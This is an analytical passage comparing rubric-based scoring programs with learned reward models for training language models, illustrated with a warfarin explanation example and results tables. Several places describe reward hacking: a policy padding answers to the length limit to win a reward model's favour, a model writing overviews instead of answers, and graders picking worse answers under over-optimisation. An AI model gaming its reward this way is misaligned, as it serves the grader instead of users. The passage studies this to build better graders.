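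In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. GPT-4o-mini's own score did not indicate when to stop training. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, choosing the version with the smallest gap lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, while choosing the version that the training judge scored highest lost 0.45 to 1.81. The benefit was modest because the panel's score declined only modestly in these runs. It could be much larger in a run like the science one in *Rubric Dropout*, where the score fell more than 20 points from its peak.

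Because the rubric defines the target, the gap does not measure anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet graders without a rubric preferred the original model. If the warfarin rubric omitted the signs of bleeding, a policy that learned to write answers like B would appear to improve steadily.

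## Scoring programs and learned reward models compared

A learned reward model can also overlook the missing signs of bleeding, if the raters whose choices it learned from overlooked them. The two kinds of grader otherwise differ in most respects:

| | Scoring program | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the standard is written | Code, prompts and criteria that anyone can read | The model's weights |
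| Labels needed | None for training, a few for testing the program | Thousands of comparisons or ratings |
| Inspecting and correcting a verdict | Each criterion has its own verdict, and a developer can edit the criterion | A single number, which only new examples and retraining can correct |
| Cost per answer | One or more judge calls, often one per criterion | One pass through the model |
| Typical error | Credit for missing content, or a requirement nobody listed | Credit for features that tend to accompany preferred answers, such as length or a confident tone |

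The right-hand column describes scalar reward models, not generative ones, which write out their reasons. Researchers have to train the same model with each kind of grader to learn which produces better policies.

### Checklists and preference tuning

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using checklists for 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. For each instruction, four small models wrote answers of varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B then turned the possible failures into a list of weighted yes/no questions. In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added one item to every checklist requiring a direct response in a suitable tone without off-topic material.

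The 7-billion-parameter model wrote two answers to each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. For items that code could check exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, a generated program also gave a score of 0 or 100, and the two scores counted equally. The answer with the higher weighted average was labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

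For comparison, two learned reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), chose between answers in the same way, as did Qwen2.5-72B without a checklist. The first three benchmarks in the table test whether answers meet stated requirements, and the last two compare general answers with another model's.

| Source of the choices | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
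|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| LLM judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| LLM judge and code, with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

In "Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models", checklists were the only method that improved every score, but the results don't fully support the title. Checklists won on the three benchmarks that most resemble checklists. Both reward models beat checklists on AlpacaEval, with Skywork ahead by 8.6 points, or 4.4 after adjusting for length. Skywork also won narrowly on Arena-Hard.

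Some of the checklists' wins are small too. Viswanathan and colleagues note that their models' IFEval scores varied moderately, so the 1.3-point gain there could be partly noise. Skywork's four IFEval scores also average 76.4, not the printed 76.0. On InFoBench, the lead over ArmoRM is only 0.6 points. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the InFoBench test in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, and the checklist-trained model scored 81.5 instead of 84.1, while the original model scored 76.0 instead of 78.1. The gain from checklists held up, but both scores changed by more than 2 points between the two evaluations, well over the 0.6-point lead.

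The results are more convincing as evidence that checklists improve a judge. Without a checklist, the same 72-billion-parameter judge made the model worse on all five benchmarks. In one example, the user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" The judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the garbled string 0, though the code check passed both.

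FollowBench also has separate scores for content constraints, which narrow what counts as a valid answer to an open question. Of the constraints in the experiment, these are the most similar to requiring that an explanation of warfarin include the signs of bleeding. Checklists raised the score on them from 60.0 to 66.4, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8 and ArmoRM to 58.4.

But the reward models were usually better at predicting preferences. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the Skywork reward model picked the preferred answer 98.1% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the checklists. On the safety part, the figures were 93.0% and 71.4%. The researchers say checklists are no substitute for safety training.

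Because the experiment used DPO, it provides little evidence of how well the graders would work in online reinforcement learning. The policy learned from a fixed set of answers that the graders had already scored, so it had less opportunity to exploit their weaknesses than it would have had under GRPO. The instructions were also general, with no special focus on medicine.

Grading time would also be a problem in an online run. Grading the answers took about four days on eight H100 processors, or roughly 10 seconds of processor time per answer. At that rate, the same machine would need nearly five days to grade the 320,000 answers in Gunjal and colleagues' medical run. Averaging 5 scores instead of 25 cut the time by 55% and kept much of the benefit.

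### Changing the grader during reinforcement learning

Jia and colleagues changed only the reward in an online run with a 235-billion-parameter policy. Their grader, OpenRS, compares each answer with another from the same group. An untrained judge lists the differences, turns them into weighted criteria and gives a verdict from −2 to 2 on each. Deterministic checks then add or subtract points. A simpler version scores each answer separately.

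| Benchmark | Scalar reward model | OpenRS, separate scores | OpenRS, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Almost three quarters of the gain in the average comes from JudgeMark, which measures how well a model grades creative writing, a skill of little use to a patient. Without JudgeMark, the average rises by only one point, mostly because of IFScale, a test of following many instructions at once. The scalar reward model still scored higher on EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding. These results come from a single policy model. Scoring took 45% of each training step's time, even with the judge running on 128 processors.

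### A small learned scorer and human readers

Learned graders can be very small. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes PrefBERT, a model with 150 million parameters trained on about 19,000 rated examples. Given a reference answer and a new answer, it predicts how people would rate the new one from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

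The researchers used PrefBERT as the reward in GRPO runs on about 29,500 prompts, roughly a third of them from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Other runs instead used word overlap with the reference answer or a 3-billion-parameter scalar reward model. GPT-4 rated answers to the whole test set, and four of the paper's authors rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

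| Reward for Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Word overlap | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| Scalar reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the policy trained with the scalar reward model about the same as the one trained with PrefBERT, but the human raters disliked the long answers from the scalar model's policy, which had reached the 1,024-token limit by step 60. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also rely on LLM judges, so Skywork's wins there may partly reflect qualities that people would not value, even after correcting for length.

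The human results also have problems. The raters had a stake in PrefBERT. The policy trained with PrefBERT also has an overall rating of 3.36, which is lower than its rating on any of the three prompt sets that make up the total, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. On the Reddit questions, which are the closest to patient explanations, the raters gave this policy 3.55, the original model 3.31 and the policy trained with the scalar reward model 2.30.

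PrefBERT needs less compute than an LLM judge, but it requires a reference answer for every training prompt. The experiment did not compare PrefBERT with a rubric or checklist, so it shows that a learned scorer can guide GRPO on long answers, but not that it does so better than a scoring program.

### Criteria learned from preferences

Some graders belong in both columns of the first table. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, which is built from two copies of Qwen3-8B. One writes criteria for a prompt, and the other, the judge, uses them to choose between two answers. Training alternates between the two, starting with the judge, and rewards each when the judge's choice matches the label in a preference dataset.

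Anyone can read the resulting criteria, but raters' preferences determine which ones the rubric writer learns to produce. Suppose most raters preferred answer B on warfarin because it was warmer. A rubric that mentioned reassurance and left out the signs of bleeding would then lead the judge to choose B, and training would reward the writer for it. A clinician who read the rubric could at least see the omission.

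Preference training greatly improved accuracy. Qwen3-8B, prompted to write rubrics and make judgements without this training, averaged 58.9% on a set of preference benchmarks. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%, although its training also included examples of rubrics and judgements to imitate.

Rubric-ARROW, which Jiang and colleagues built in much the same way, scores each answer separately. Its score for a criterion is the probability the judge assigns to "true" minus the probability it assigns to "false". This distinguishes answers that would tie under yes/no verdicts. On InFoBench, yes/no verdicts tied on 140 of 488 pairs. The probabilities broke 98 of those ties correctly, while random numbers broke 63 correctly. On another benchmark with 115 ties, the probabilities did hardly better than random numbers, breaking 68 correctly compared with 67.

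Jiang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using several graders to provide rewards. RM-R1 is a generative reward model, and RIFL is another trained grader that uses rubrics.

| Reward | IFEval | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork (scalar) | 77.9 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
| RM-R1 | 78.4 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
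| RIFL | 78.6 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.9 | 49.3 |

With the two benchmarks weighted equally, the rubric-based grader Rubric-ARROW averaged 65.4, the scalar model Skywork 63.0, and RIFL, another rubric-based grader, 61.9. Rubric-ARROW is itself a learned reward model, so its lead is not evidence for programs that don't use preference labels.

A test of over-optimisation had a similar result. On 100 prompts, each grader picked the best of a growing number of sampled answers, and a frontier model scored the picks against the benchmark's own rubric. With more than eight answers to choose from, Skywork's picks got worse. So did those of Rubric-RM, an earlier system with written criteria, which shows that written criteria alone do not protect a grader from over-optimisation. Rubric-ARROW's picks stayed close to the best available.

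Even OpenRS, whose judge has no special training, depends on human preferences to some extent. Its judge writes criteria by following general guidelines. Jia and colleagues refined these guidelines by trying out edits and keeping those that agreed best with about 2,000 human choices, which raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%. This process uses far fewer labels than most reward models need, and it produces text that a person can edit.

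A developer could also use a learned score as one part of a scoring program. In the warfarin program, a model trained on patients' choices could replace the judge's opinion on clarity. Its raw scores have no fixed scale, so the program might instead use the share of the group's other answers that each answer outscores. Clarity would still count for a tenth of the reward, and the checks on claims and bleeding signs would not change. This would limit the damage from the learned model's biases, except when the answers tie on everything else and the learned score alone determines the update. None of the experiments above tested such a mixture.

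### Matters of taste

The best argument for learned models is still that they can learn qualities people recognise but cannot describe, and creative writing is a natural test of this. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying et al., 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of paired texts that differ in subjective quality but not noticeably in grammar, factual accuracy or length. Scalar reward models picked the better text 52.7% of the time, barely above chance, while generative reward models that reasoned before choosing reached 81.8%. Larger models were not reliably better, and individual models' accuracy ranged from 18.2% to 92% across genres. LLM judges that reasoned but were not trained for the task did not beat the trained models.

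Preference training therefore seems to help with taste, but not in the scalar form that most developers use. The 81.8% is also unusually high for a generative model. On the same benchmark, Xu and colleagues report 59.8% for a version of RM-R1 and 63.2% for Rubric-ARM, the best of the graders they compared.

The benchmark is also a weaker test of taste that nobody can put into words because its labels come from a written rubric. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), 11 professional evaluators spent eight hours learning to apply the rubric, then scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The text that did better on these criteria was labelled the better one in each pair. On the other hand, a scalar model trained on general preferences may do badly here simply because it has seen few judgements of fiction or poetry.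 One trained on the choices of writers or patients might do much better.

Jia and colleagues' benchmark results give the argument some support. They compared a scalar Skywork model, trained on 26 million preference pairs, with OpenRS using an untrained judge of the same size and model family.

| Benchmark | Skywork | OpenRS |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences, in Chinese | 76.4 | 73.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 78.2 | 75.1 |
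| RM-Bench | 82.6 | 92.4 |
| JudgeBench | 73.4 | 89.5 |

The learned model was better at predicting which answer users liked. OpenRS was far better on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively wrong, and on RM-Bench, where an attractive style can hide a mistake. For medical advice, spotting errors matters more than predicting what users like, though a patient who finds an explanation cold or confusing may not act on it.

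Preference training has so far added little to rubrics for policies that write fiction. On a creative writing benchmark, policies trained with Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW scored between 39.0 and 40.5, compared with 38.8 for one trained with the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*.

### Comparisons in medicine

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources of reward on HealthBench's hard conversations, but all of them were rubrics. GPT-4o wrote the criteria from five points of view: a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. For a prompt requesting an analysis of every company on the NASDAQ, a rubric from a single point of view required the answer to list them all, while the combined rubric required it to state that this was impractical.

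Training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 2,000 general prompts raised its HealthBench score from 25.6 to 32.1 with the combined rubrics and to 28.7 with the best single-viewpoint rubrics. Part of the combined rubrics' advantage may come from the larger number of criteria that five viewpoints produce. A preference-prediction test controlled for this by using five rounds of single-viewpoint writing, and the combined rubrics still did better, 51.2% to 43.9%, but the comparison of trained policies had no such control.

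*Rubrics as Rewards* had no learned reward model among its trained baselines either. *Chasing the Tail* used both kinds of grader on health prompts, but in separate experiments. The policy trained on its refined rubrics scored higher on HealthBench than the policies trained with its learned reward models. The gap is only suggestive, because the experiments were not designed to compare the two and HealthBench consists of rubrics.

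None of these experiments compares a scoring program with a learned reward model on medical explanations that people then read. The closest is the clinicians' evaluation of G-CARL, the system that explains medical reports, but the alternative they saw was trained on an LLM judge's overall score instead of a learned reward model. For the warfarin question, a direct test would train one policy on patients' choices between explanations and another on a clinician's list. Patients would then read the policies' explanations and say when they would seek urgent care.
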